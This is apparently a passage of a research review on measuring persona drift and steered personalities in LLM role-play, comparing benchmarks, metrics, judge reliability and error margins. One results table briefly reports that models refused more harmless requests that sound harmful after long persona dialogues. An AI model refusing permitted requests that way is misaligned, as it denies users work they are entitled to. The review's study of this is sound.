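Having two models talk to each other makes the cause of any drift even harder to identify. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. Persona-Evolve also has eight turns, so its dialogues may be long enough for drift to appear. However, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) object in *Persistent Personas?* that experiments like Li's mix the effects of a long conversation with those of two models influencing each other.

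*SPASM* (2026) also has two models converse, but tests the persona outside the conversation. Before every turn, a separate call gives the model its persona prompt, the conversation so far and a fixed set of questions about stable facts, such as the persona's job. The answers never enter the conversation, so the questions cannot influence it. The researchers convert the answers to embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing meaning, and measure how much these differ from the embeddings of the answers given before the conversation began.

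Because the questions stay the same, a growing distance between the answers is easier to interpret than a change in the dialogue itself. The distance shows that the answers have changed, but not whether they have got worse. A question about how Marcus feels today should get a different answer after a visit from the health inspector, so the method works only for attributes that should stay fixed.

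### Test questions after a long dialogue

Luz de Araujo and colleagues use a similar idea, which they call dialogue conditioning, to measure much more than the persona. They first have a model hold a long conversation in character and save it. Then they cut the conversation off at some point, add a question from an existing test, and score the answer. For a set of test questions *D*, the score after *k* rounds is

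*M*ₖ = (1/|*D*|) Σ *s*(*f*(*p*, *h*ₖ, *x*))

Here *p* is the persona prompt, *h*ₖ is the first *k* rounds of the saved conversation, *x* is a test question, *f* is the model's answer and *s* is the score for that answer. Only *h*ₖ changes between measurements, so any change in the score comes from the conversation. Reusing a saved 102-round conversation also requires only 102 replies besides the answers, whereas holding a new one for each of 450 safety questions would require 45,900.

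The study covered seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and the closed model Gemini-2.5-flash. They played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. Each model also went through the same conversations without a persona, which gives a baseline. All conversations had 102 user messages, fixed in advance and identical for every model, and they came in two types:

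- In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviews the character with questions such as where it grew up or what it fears. GPT-4o wrote these questions.
- In goal-oriented dialogues, the user makes ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or an itinerary for Lyon. These came from PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and language models.

The researchers ran every dialogue twice, with the questions in different orders, and tested the models at ten points, from before the first round to after all 102. The second test came at round 11, later than the end of a Persona-Evolve dialogue.

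The replies within the dialogues were first rated for knowledge of the character, style and staying in character. All three ratings declined as the dialogues went on, and more so in goal-oriented dialogues. But these ratings compare answers to different questions. A model playing Lestat has more opportunity to show his character when asked "Tell me about your childhood" than when asked about the distance between the poles. The test questions provide a fairer comparison because they are the same after both types of dialogue.

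| Test | After persona-directed dialogue | After goal-oriented dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five interview | Traits move away from the character's and towards the baseline's | The same, but more strongly |
| Questions about the character's life and expertise | Answers get worse | Answers get worse by a similar amount |
| General instructions | Answers improve towards the baseline | Answers improve, then get worse |
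| Instructions with exact constraints | No clear trend | Decline, mostly not statistically significant |
| Harmful requests | More refusals | More refusals |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | More refusals | No such rise |

The Big Five results support the view that a model falls out of character faster during ordinary tasks than during interviews, but the results on questions about the character's life do not, because they did not differ significantly between the two types of dialogue. A model may answer questions about Lestat's life about equally well after either type but show less of his temperament after a conversation about recipes and travel plans.

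In most of the tests, the models gradually returned to their default behaviour instead of becoming erratic. The researchers also identified words that set a character's answers apart from the baseline's, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. They found 41 percent fewer such patterns after the full dialogue than at the start. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

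A model judge scored most of the tests. One of the researchers rated 250 items as a check, and overall agreement with the judge was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kappa ranged from 0.96 for refusals to 0.12 for general instructions, so the trend for general instructions is the least certain in the table.

These test dialogues differ from most real conversations. Few people ask for a joke, an opinion about God and a plan for a week in Paris in quick succession, and because the user's messages are fixed, they never follow up on the model's answers. At 102 rounds, the dialogues are also longer than 99.99 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The results are good evidence that length and subject matter can wear down a persona, but weaker evidence about how quickly this happens in ordinary use.

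All of these personas came from prompts, so the study shows what steering would have to prevent but doesn't test whether steering can prevent it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the persona prompt is diluted as the conversation grows. A trait vector would not be diluted in the same way, because the researcher adds it again at every token. If so, steering might have a larger advantage over a prompt late in a conversation than early on. A simple way to test this would be to place Persona-Evolve's scenarios after saved dialogues of different lengths.

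### One persona across different tasks

A character can also change between kinds of writing, even if it is stable within one conversation. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five models the same personas in five tasks: answering a survey, writing an 800-word personal story, writing 20 Facebook updates, answering single questions and holding a short chat. In the chat, the tested model answers a question, a small Llama model responds, and the tested model replies once more. The personas specified happiness, an occupation, a political stance or a combination of Big Five traits.

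GPT-4o labelled the open-ended texts, for instance as introverted or extraverted, and the surveys had their own scoring rules. Reusens and colleagues then measured how much the labels varied, using normalised entropy:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*) / log |*X*|

*P*(*x*) is the share of responses with label *x*, and |*X*| is the number of possible labels. If all ten responses are extraverted, the entropy is 0. If nine are extraverted and one is introverted, it is 0.47, and an even split gives 1. Neutral responses count as random guesses, so a model cannot appear consistent by showing no personality.

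Entropy reveals whether the responses agree with each other, but not whether they match the persona. A character who is supposed to be anxious and is calm every time gets a perfect score. The results for personality show why this matters:

| Model | Entropy of personality when the prompt assigns a personality | Entropy of personality when the prompt assigns only an occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
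| Ministral-8B | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In all five models, personality was more consistent when the prompt assigned only an occupation than when it assigned a personality. Prompts about happiness or politics alone did not have this effect in every model. A model told to be a nurse or a pilot probably keeps its usual agreeable, conscientious manner in every task, and stereotypes about the job may contribute. The personality prompts included every combination of traits, many of which went against this default. Reusens and colleagues found that models had particular trouble expressing antagonism, neuroticism and low conscientiousness, so readers need the separate scores for each characteristic to interpret the entropy.

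They also report that extra context made the models more consistent, but their chats contained only two replies from the model, and the judge read both together. A second reply gives the judge more text in which to recognise a trait but leaves almost no time for the trait to fade, so this result does not necessarily contradict the decline in *Persistent Personas?*.

Steering would be worth testing in this framework, because a vector extracted from answers to questions may work less well in a story or a Facebook post. Persona-Evolve can't be used to test this, because all of its scenarios require a reply to a situation.

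### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the user's turns | Number of turns | Do earlier answers matter? | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Evolve | GPT-4.1-mini, in advance | 8 scenarios with one reply each | They do not affect later scenarios; their effect on later replies is unclear | A mood or manner that does not fit the scene |
| Prepared follow-up questions | Researchers or a model, in advance | About 13 in PERSIST | They can influence later replies, but not the questions | Giving up a principle under pressure |
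| Live simulated user or characters | A model, during the conversation | Varies | Yes, for both sides | Poor reactions, broken promises, being talked out of the role |
| Two models talking | The other model, during the conversation | Varies; drift within 8 rounds in one experiment | Yes, for both sides | Drift, though its cause may be the other model |
| Dialogue conditioning | GPT-4o or real users, in advance | Up to 102, then one test question | They influence the answer to the test question, but not what the user asks | Gradual return to default behaviour, and changes in other abilities |
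| One persona across tasks | Researchers, in advance; a small model writes one turn in the chat | 1, or 2 replies in the chat | Only in the chat | Traits that appear in one kind of writing but not in another |

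## What the metrics measure

A multi-turn test can detect personality drift only if its metrics measure it. Persona-Evolve takes each character through eight connected scenes, but Feng and colleagues score each scene separately. The names of some of their metrics also don't match what the judge assesses.

### Persona-Evolve's four metrics

In every scenario, GPT-4.1-mini compares a steered reply with one from the vanilla model. It picks a winner on each of four metrics and then an overall winner. Feng and colleagues define the metrics differently in their main text and in the judge's prompt, which they print in an appendix.

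| Metric | Definition in the main text | Question in the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trait adherence | Fit with the specified traits or emotional states | Which reply better matches the expected traits and emotional state? |
| Role consistency | Keeping the persona's core attributes, without contradictions across turns | Which reply better maintains the character's role and identity? |
| Response authenticity | Fit with the style and content expected in the scenario | "Response appropriateness": which reply better matches the expected style and context? |
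| Information fidelity | Depth and relevance to the context | "Insightfulness": which reply shows more depth, thoughtfulness and analytical reasoning? |

The judge's prompt contains the two replies, the character's name and role, the expected emotion and style of response, and the context. It doesn't include Big Five traits or the behavioural tendencies in the persona's profile, so the judge has to assess trait adherence mostly from the expected emotion and style. If the steered Marcus wins, he probably sounded more overwhelmed than the unsteered one, which is weak evidence about his lasting character.

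Role consistency matches its definition less closely, because the prompt has no field for earlier answers. The judge would detect it if Marcus claimed to be an accountant, but would probably miss the contradiction if he said in the second scene that he works alone and complained about his staff in the fifth. The prompt also instructs the judge to consider the persona's background but has no field for it. The context may supply some of this missing information, depending on what GPT-4.1-mini wrote there.

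"Authenticity" measures how well a reply fits a description of the expected style, and GPT-4.1-mini also wrote that description. Despite its name, the metric doesn't measure whether a reader would take the reply for a real person's. A reply that reads like a caricature of a stressed cook could still fit the description perfectly.

Information fidelity has the most misleading name, because the judge compares depth and reasoning and has no list of facts to check. Feng and colleagues nevertheless interpret its lower win rates as a sign that it is hard to keep facts accurate while adapting a personality. If the model made up Marcus's broken generator and difficult health inspector, those details should lower its score on a test of fidelity, but might raise its score on a test of insightfulness. Insightfulness can also conflict with the persona. A man struggling to keep up with a queue is unlikely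 to produce much analytical reasoning, so a low score on this metric could mean that the steering worked.

It is doubtful that the other three metrics measure three separate things. The judge answers all the questions at once from the same information, and the three win rates are within 4.2 points of each other for every model. The steered replies may have been better on all three counts, but the judge may also have based all three answers on one overall impression.

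### What a win rate leaves out

For each metric, the win rate is

*W* = (100/*N*) Σ 1[the judge prefers the steered reply in scenario *i*]

The bracket equals 1 if the steered reply wins and 0 if it loses, and *N* is 800. Ties are impossible. If steering made no difference, an unbiased judge would produce a win rate of about 50 percent.

This formula doesn't account for the size of each win or the order of the scenarios. Suppose we could score how strongly Marcus shows the intended trait in each reply, from 0 to 100, and the judge always preferred the higher-scoring reply.

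| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 80 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Vanilla | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The steered model wins every turn, so its win rate is 100 percent. Its mean score is 56.9. To measure the decline, we can fit a straight line through the scores *y*ₜ:

slope = Σ (*t* − *t̄*)(*y*ₜ − *ȳ*) / Σ (*t* − *t̄*)²

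Here *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages of the turn numbers and the scores. The result is −287.5/42, or about −6.8 points per turn. By the last turn, the steered model's lead has fallen from 50 points to 5, but its win rate is still 100 percent. A model that scored 80 on every turn, or 31 on every turn, would also have a win rate of 100 percent.

Feng and colleagues chose paired comparisons because they consider them better than a rating scale at picking up subtle differences. That is reasonable, since a judge might give both replies a 4 out of 5 and still clearly prefer one. But researchers could collect ratings as well. They could also report the win rate separately for each of the eight positions in the dialogue. This would not help in the example above, but it would reveal a decline large enough to make the steered model lose some comparisons.

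However, a falling trait score isn't always drift. If the storyline takes Marcus from overwhelmed to relieved, his nervousness ought to fall, and the eight scores in the table could be right. To distinguish drift from intended change, a test needs a target *g*ₜ for each turn, and can then track the error |*y*ₜ − *g*ₜ|. The error grows from 0 to 45 if the target stays at 80, but is zero throughout if the targets match the falling scores. Persona-Evolve already specifies an emotion in words for every scene, so it would mainly need an intensity for each one.

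### Comparing a reply with the persona and with earlier replies

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, developed three metrics that cover a whole conversation. They studied models that play a chat partner, a student or a patient in therapy. The simulated patients often went from clinically depressed to thriving within a few turns.

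All three metrics use a model judge *J*, which returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they are not. Prompt-to-line consistency compares every line *r*ₜ with the persona prompt *P*:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ)

*T* is the number of lines. Line-to-line consistency compares each line with all the lines before it:

*C* = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ minᵢ *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ)

The sum starts at the second line, and the minimum runs over all earlier lines *i*, so a line fails if it conflicts with even one of them. Persona-Evolve's definition of role consistency requires this check.

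Q&A consistency uses *K* questions about the persona, such as whether the patient is comfortable in crowds. The researchers derive a reference answer *a*ₖ from the persona prompt. After each turn, a model infers an answer *â*ₜₖ from the dialogue so far, and the judge compares the two:

*C* = (1/*TK*) Σ Σ *J*(*a*ₖ, *â*ₜₖ)

The metrics can give the same model very different scores. When Llama-8B-Instruct played a chat partner, it scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency but 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency. It rarely contradicted itself, but more than a third of its lines didn't fit the persona. A model that drops its persona in the first line and never returns to it could still get a perfect line-to-line score.

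Prompt-to-line consistency comes closest of the three to what most people mean by staying in character, but it doesn't distinguish drift from justified change. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "may in fact penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective". A simulated patient who feels slightly better after forty turns of good counselling could lose points just like one who recovers at once. This matters more when the metric is used for training. Abdulhai and colleagues used it as the reward in reinforcement learning and raised the score by 58.5 percent in open-ended conversation, but a patient trained this way might learn never to feel better.

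The metric may also favour dull characters. A line like "Thanks, see you tomorrow" contradicts almost no persona, so a lenient judge would pass it. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that Llama's dialogues were richer than the other models' but often less consistent, and suggest a possible trade-off between the two. Because the formula averages over all lines, ten failures at the start count the same as ten at the end. The researchers partly addressed this by testing dialogues of 10, 20, 40 and 60 turns.

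Line-to-line consistency has a different problem with length. Later lines are compared with more earlier lines, so the judge has more chances to report a conflict by mistake. If it did so in 1 percent of pairs, independently, the eighth line of a fully consistent dialogue would pass with probability 0.99⁷, or 93 percent, and the sixtieth with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or 55 percent. The score would fall as the dialogue grew, even though the character had not changed. Scores as high as 0.99 suggest that this judge made far fewer such errors, at least in casual chat, but a researcher would want to know its error rate before attributing a decline to drift.

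Q&A consistency depends on what has come up in the conversation. If the patient never mentions crowds, the model that infers the answer has to guess, and a wrong guess looks like a change of character. The inference also uses the whole dialogue so far, so old evidence can hide a recent change. For example, the inferred answer may still be "anxious" after twenty anxious turns followed by two cheerful ones.

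### Repeating the same questions

*SPASM* avoids some of this guesswork because the model answers the questions itself, outside the conversation. The questions in its experiments concern values, coping and motivation:

- "What values or principles guide how you make decisions in this situation?"
- "When you face stress or uncertainty, what approach do you usually take" to deal with it?
- "What motivates you at this stage of your life?"

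If *u*₀ is the embedding of an answer given before the conversation and *u*ₜ is that of the answer at turn *t*, the drift is

*D*ₜ = 1 − (*u*₀ · *u*ₜ) / (‖*u*₀‖ ‖*u*ₜ‖)

This is one minus the cosine between the two embeddings, so it can range from 0 to 2. To summarise a whole dialogue, the researchers plot drift against turns and calculate the area under the curve. If they ask the questions at turns *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, they can approximate it as

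area ≈ Σ (*t*ⱼ₊₁ − *t*ⱼ)(*D*ⱼ + *D*ⱼ₊₁)/2

where *D*ⱼ is the drift at turn *t*ⱼ.

The area under the drift curve measures total drift but not when it happened. Over eight turns, a character who jumps to a drift of 0.2 at once and stays there has an area of 1.6, and so does one who drifts steadily from 0 to 0.4. The curve is more informative than its area because it shows that only the second character is getting worse.

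The method assumes that two paraphrases of the same answer have nearly the same embedding. The researchers reduce random variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most likely next token every time. But the conversation can still change an answer without changing the character. After a long discussion of his generator, Marcus may mention it when explaining how he copes with stress, which changes the embedding even if his way of coping is the same. This is especially likely with the first question, which refers to "this situation".

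Low drift doesn't show that a model portrays a persona well, because drift is measured from the model's own first answer rather than from the persona. A model that plays Marcus as calm before the conversation and at every later turn has almost no drift, even if his persona isn't calm.

It is also hard to tell what counts as a large amount of drift. *SPASM* tested a new way of presenting the conversation history, in which each model sees its own lines marked as "self" and the other speaker's as "partner". When GPT-4o-mini played both speakers, this reduced the drift measure by only 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. Human annotators also checked a sample of conversations for "echoing", where one speaker takes over the other's role, such as a client who starts giving advice. They found it in 82 percent of those with the ordinary history and in none with the new one. Echoing and drift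 are separate measures, so they needn't change by the same amount. Still, a drift score would be easier to interpret if it were reported with the distance between paraphrases of the same answer and the distance between two different characters' answers.

To apply the method to a steered model, the researcher also has to decide how to steer the answers to the extra questions. Persona-Flow normally sets its coefficients from the persona and the current input. Here the input would be the same question every time, so the coefficients would be nearly the same too. The test would show whether the growing conversation changes the model's answers under fixed steering, but not whether Persona-Flow set good coefficients during the conversation.

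### Authenticity measured against people

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, a study from September 2026, comes closer to testing authenticity in the usual sense because it compares steered characters with real people. The researchers wanted simulated users who behave less like helpful assistants. They had a model reflect on each of 720 real dialogues twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then used the difference between the average activations for the two roles as a vector for the user role.

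They then had Qwen 3.5 9B play a student in maths tutoring sessions. They added the vector at one layer, scaled to the size of the activation:

*h* ← *h* + α‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

With α = 0.3, the added vector is 30 percent as long as the activation, so these coefficients are not comparable with Feng and colleagues'. A model judge compared each simulated session with the corresponding real student's session and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. It rated writing style on 12 features, such as spelling and sentence complexity, and interaction style on 16, such as how the student approaches a problem.

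Steering at α = 0.3 made the simulated students write a little more like real ones, raising writing similarity from 2.10 to 2.33. It did not make them behave more like real students overall, as interaction similarity was 3.13 with or without steering.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5 Mini label four behaviours in each message. The table shows the percentage of messages with each behaviour.

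| | Doubt | Misunder-standing | Mistake | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 33.7 | 21.5 | 9.7 | 37.1 |
| No steering | 39.4 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 75.1 |
| α = 0.1 | 40.5 | 4.0 | 14.8 | 73.6 |
| α = 0.2 | 45.7 | 7.5 | 16.8 | 77.3 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.2 | 18.9 | 24.7 | 73.2 |

Strong steering brought the rate of misunderstandings close to that of real students, but it pushed doubts and mistakes far above their human rates and barely changed the number of questions. The gap between simulated and real students, averaged over the four behaviours, grew from 16.2 to 19.3 percentage points.

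A paired comparison could miss this. If a judge had to pick the message that sounds more like a struggling student, the one with more doubts and mistakes would probably win, and the win rate would rise as the students became less realistic. Comparing the model's rates with the human rates can reveal this exaggeration. Marcus's steered reply could also be exaggerated. It sounds more overwhelmed than the vanilla one, but we can't tell whether it is too overwhelmed without examples of how busy food truck owners answer such invitations.

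The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested whether the model could predict when a user would give up on a conversation, using real dialogues that ended after eight turns. With steering at α = 0.3, the model predicted in 67 percent of the dialogues that the user would leave, up from 48 percent without steering. But it named the correct turn in only 4.4 percent of cases, the same as without steering. A reader who saw only the first result might conclude that steering had made the model much more sensitive to users' frustration.

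Resembling people in general is also different from resembling a particular person. When the prompt included a profile of a student's writing style, steering at α = 0.3 reduced the overall similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. Another judge ranked four versions of each conversation by how clearly they showed the features in the profile. The strongest steering came last 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The vector made everyone more like an average user. A trait vector could similarly make every nervous character nervous in the same way. A metric that scores characters one at a time would not reveal this.

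The researchers also tried a measure that needs no judge. They projected the unsteered model's activations onto the vector and averaged over the tokens of each reply:

*a* = average of (*h* · *v*)/‖*v*‖

Conversations with a higher *a* were rated as more similar to the human ones (a correlation of 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for length). The measure is useful for tracking drift in an unsteered model, but it can't show whether steering works, because adding a multiple of *v* to the activations raises *a* at that layer whatever the model writes. A researcher could avoid this problem by feeding the finished text to an unsteered copy of the model and measuring the activations there.

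Human raters are another option. In *Beyond Prompt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B to simulate patients with impaired memory, attention and other faculties, for training clinical staff. People rated the realism of ten-turn dialogues on a five-point scale, following an established scheme for assessing actors who play patients. The researchers considered model judges too imprecise for this. When a model played the therapist, the steered patients scored 3.96, compared with 3.83 for the best prompted version, which used the much stronger GPT-5. With human therapists, the scores were 3.94 and 3.91. The raters were volunteers from the research group and academic colleagues, with some training in the subject. They did not compare the simulated patients with transcripts of real ones.

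Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also had a good way of checking whether the intended impairment came through. The evaluators read a dialogue without knowing which impairment the researchers had assigned, then chose up to two from a list that included "healthy". If *d*ᵢ is the assigned impairment and *E*ᵢ is the set of choices for dialogue *i*, the score is

*C* = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*d*ᵢ ∈ *E*ᵢ]

A second score counts how often evaluators chose an impairment that the researchers had not assigned. With a model as the therapist, human evaluators recognised the steered impairment in 84 percent of dialogues but also named a wrong one in 32 percent. In Persona-Evolve, the judge knows the expected emotion and only has to decide which reply comes closer. A blind version, in which the judge names the emotion from a list, would show whether Marcus comes across as overwhelmed or merely rude.

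### Questionnaires and behaviour

A personality questionnaire is simpler than any of these metrics, and researchers can repeat it at any point in a conversation. But the answers can be stable without matching the intended personality. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned models on about 2,100 personal essays whose writers had known Big Five profiles. Fine-tuning reduced the variance of questionnaire answers by about 15 to 33 percent. The researchers then tested whether the models could reproduce each of the 32 possible profiles in which every trait is either high or low. No fine-tuned model reproduced more than two profiles exactly, compared with one expected by chance. The best result was three, from a model that had not been fine-tuned.

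Scoring each trait separately can make such results look better than they are, because a model can score well on individual traits but rarely portray the complete character. Guessing gets half of the answers right for a single trait. A model that is right 60 percent of the time on each of five independent traits would match the whole profile about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵).

Questionnaires also measure what a model reports about itself, which may differ from what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and a test of self-regulation, then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model was told that some cards carried a penalty and chose how many to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then was given the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers counted how often it changed its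 answer to agree with the user.

Only about 24 percent of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction found in studies of people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly increased its self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had practically no effect on how often it gave in to the user (0.03).

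There are reasons not to read too much into this gap. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), a group that largely overlaps with Han and colleagues' team, point out that broad traits are weak predictors of specific acts in people too. They compare the Big Five with questions about the intention to do one particular thing, which predict human behaviour much better. They add that earlier work may have hidden some of the coherence between answers and actions by testing them in separate sessions. In Han and colleagues' study, answers and actions also matched more closely for some large models, with 82 percent of links in the expected direction for the largest Qwen model. The match was no better than chance for the small Llama and Qwen models, which are closer in size to those in most steering studies.

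Feng and colleagues cite this work as their reason for turning the Big Five questionnaire into scenarios. A scenario might describe a job interview tomorrow morning and ask the model how it would prepare, instead of asking whether it is careless. GPT-4.1-mini then rates the answer from 1 to 5. This is an improvement because the model has to produce something that a careless person might say. But the answer is still only a statement about what the model would do, and a model that describes a chaotic evening before the interview might organise a real task well.

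How much this matters depends on what the personality is for. If Marcus only has to sound frazzled, his words are the behaviour, but if he also has to make decisions, the trait needs to show in those too. Steering changed his tone, but both of his replies postponed the same decision, so it did not clearly change what he did. A dialogue test could include choices that depend on the trait, such as whether he gives in when a customer keeps demanding a refund he doesn't owe.

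## Results on Persona-Evolve

For all six models in Feng and colleagues' results table, GPT-4.1-mini chose the steered reply in most of the 800 scenarios. The figures are win rates in percent, so 50 would be a tie.

| Model | Trait adherence | Role consistency | Response authenticity | Information fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.0 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 61.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.7 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 61.4 | 83.4 |
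| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.8 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 59.3 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.9 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 57.2 | 83.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 74.3 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 48.0 | 73.2 |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 91%", which is the best overall result. The average over the six models is 82.5%. The judge chose the steered reply 2.7 times as often as the vanilla one with Ministral-8B, and almost ten times as often with Qwen3-4B.

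Win rates for information fidelity, which the judge's prompt treats as insightfulness, are far lower. Feng and colleagues report a range of 43.8 to 61.4 percent and describe these results as "lower but still positive improvements." However, two of the win rates in the table are below 50 percent and are therefore losses, though both are close enough to 50 that they could be due to chance.

The 43.8 does not appear in the table. It may belong to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the seven models Feng and colleagues list as tested, which the table omits. If so, the missing row contains the one clear case of steering making replies less insightful. The text also gives 74 percent as the minimum for the other three metrics, while the table has 73.2, so the text may instead describe an earlier version of the results.

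### Three metrics or one impression

Trait adherence, role consistency and response authenticity are less than 2 points apart in every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The overall win rate is always within 1.3 points of their average.

The judge did distinguish insightfulness from the other criteria. With Qwen3-4B, the steered reply won 90.8 percent of the overall comparisons but only 49.1 percent of those on insightfulness. So in at least 41.7 percent of the scenarios, the judge preferred the steered reply overall but found the vanilla reply more insightful, evidently because its overall preference depended much more on manner than on depth.

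The three personality metrics may measure different things even though their totals are similar. On Qwen2.5-7B, the totals were 84.7 percent for trait adherence and 84.4 percent for role consistency. The judge's verdicts on these two metrics could have matched in anywhere from 69.1 to 99.7 percent of scenarios, and unrelated verdicts would match in about 74 percent. The verdicts for each scenario would show how often they matched, but Feng and colleagues report only the totals.

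Replies that capture Marcus's mood may really portray his role better too, so even near-perfect agreement between the judge's answers wouldn't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to separate halo effects from real quality in essay scoring. The raw halo measure for its model judges ranged from .48 to .79, mostly because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After a statistical adjustment for this, the average fell to .26.

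*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs to avoid halo effects. Persona-Evolve's judge considers all the questions at once. If the three win rates stayed equally close when it considered each question separately, a halo effect within a single answer could not explain why they are close.

### How precise the win rates are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from all the questions its makers could have asked. For yes-or-no scores, the standard error of a win rate *p* over *n* independent scenarios is

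SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 83.4 percent of 800, this is 1.3 points, and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, or ±2.6 points.

But the scenarios aren't independent. Eight of them share a persona, a system prompt and a storyline, and a vanilla model that plays Marcus too calmly in one scene will probably do so in others. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) adjusts for this kind of grouping with the design effect,

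DE = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of scenarios in a group and ρ is the correlation between results from the same group. The margin grows by the square root of DE. If ρ is 0.2, DE is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, and the margin for 83.4 percent becomes ±4.0 points.

| Model | Overall win rate | Margin with independent scenarios | Margin with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.4 | ±2.9 | ±4.4 |
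| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4 | ±2.6 | ±4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.4 | ±2.4 | ±3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | ±2.0 | ±3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | ±2.6 | ±4.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 73.2 | ±3.1 | ±4.8 |

The 0.2 is an assumption, because Feng and colleagues report neither error bars nor the correlation. The right value is hard to guess. Miller found that grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test and raised it by only 10 percent on another. Researchers with the individual verdicts could avoid guessing by drawing 100 dialogues at random with replacement, keeping each dialogue's eight verdicts together, recalculating the win rate and repeating this many times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples this way, with a question and its paraphrases as the group.

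In the worst case, all eight verdicts in each dialogue are the same, so the benchmark has only 100 independent results. The margin of error for Ministral-8B would then be ±8.7 points, and its 73.2 percent would still be far above 50. Luck in the choice of scenarios therefore cannot explain the preference for steered replies.

These margins don't cover systematic errors by the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested a correction for such errors with GPT-4.1-mini, the same judge, on pairs of replies that people had also compared. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when people prefer the steered reply, and *b* its accuracy when they prefer the vanilla one. If *W* is the judge's win rate as a fraction, the standard correction is

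corrected win rate = (*W* + *b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 1)

Correcting for the judge's mistakes could raise or lower the win rate. If the judge were right 86 percent of the time whichever reply people preferred, a win rate of 83.4 percent would become 96.4, because random mistakes pull the result towards 50. If it were right 95 percent of the time when people preferred the steered reply but only 60 percent when they preferred the vanilla one, the win rate would fall to 78.9. The second case is a real possibility because the judge's prompt labels the steered reply as steered and always lists it first. Feng and colleagues report no human choices between the paired replies, so nobody can calculate the correction for Persona-Evolve. In the study of the correction method, a tenth of the human-labelled pairs was enough for calibration, which would be 80 pairs here.

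The judge made each comparison once. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a benchmark with 100 comparisons, each judged once, contains about 14 incorrect outcomes, and that judging each comparison 11 times and taking the majority would reduce this to about 5. No later paper appears to have rerun Persona-Evolve or used it to test another method.

### Why the models are hard to compare

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the overall win rate rises with model size, from 78.4 to 83.4 to 85.4 percent. Feng and colleagues conclude that greater capacity improves control over personality. Chance would not readily produce the 7-point rise from the smallest model to the largest, even with ρ at 0.2, but it could easily produce the 2-point rise from 7 to 14 billion parameters.

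Outside this family, model size explains little of the difference in results. The best result comes from Qwen3-4B, the second-smallest model in the table, and the worst from the 8-billion-parameter Ministral. Feng and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B has an efficient architecture for representing personality, but they don't test this.

Each model's steered replies are compared only with its own unsteered ones, so a high win rate may reflect weak unsteered replies. Suppose steering raised one model's score for portraying characters from 30 to 50 out of 100, and another's from 70 to 75. The first would probably have the higher win rate, even though the second was better with or without steering. Qwen3-4B may respond unusually well to steering, or its unsteered replies may be unusually stiff. Having the judge compare different models' steered replies would help distinguish these explanations.

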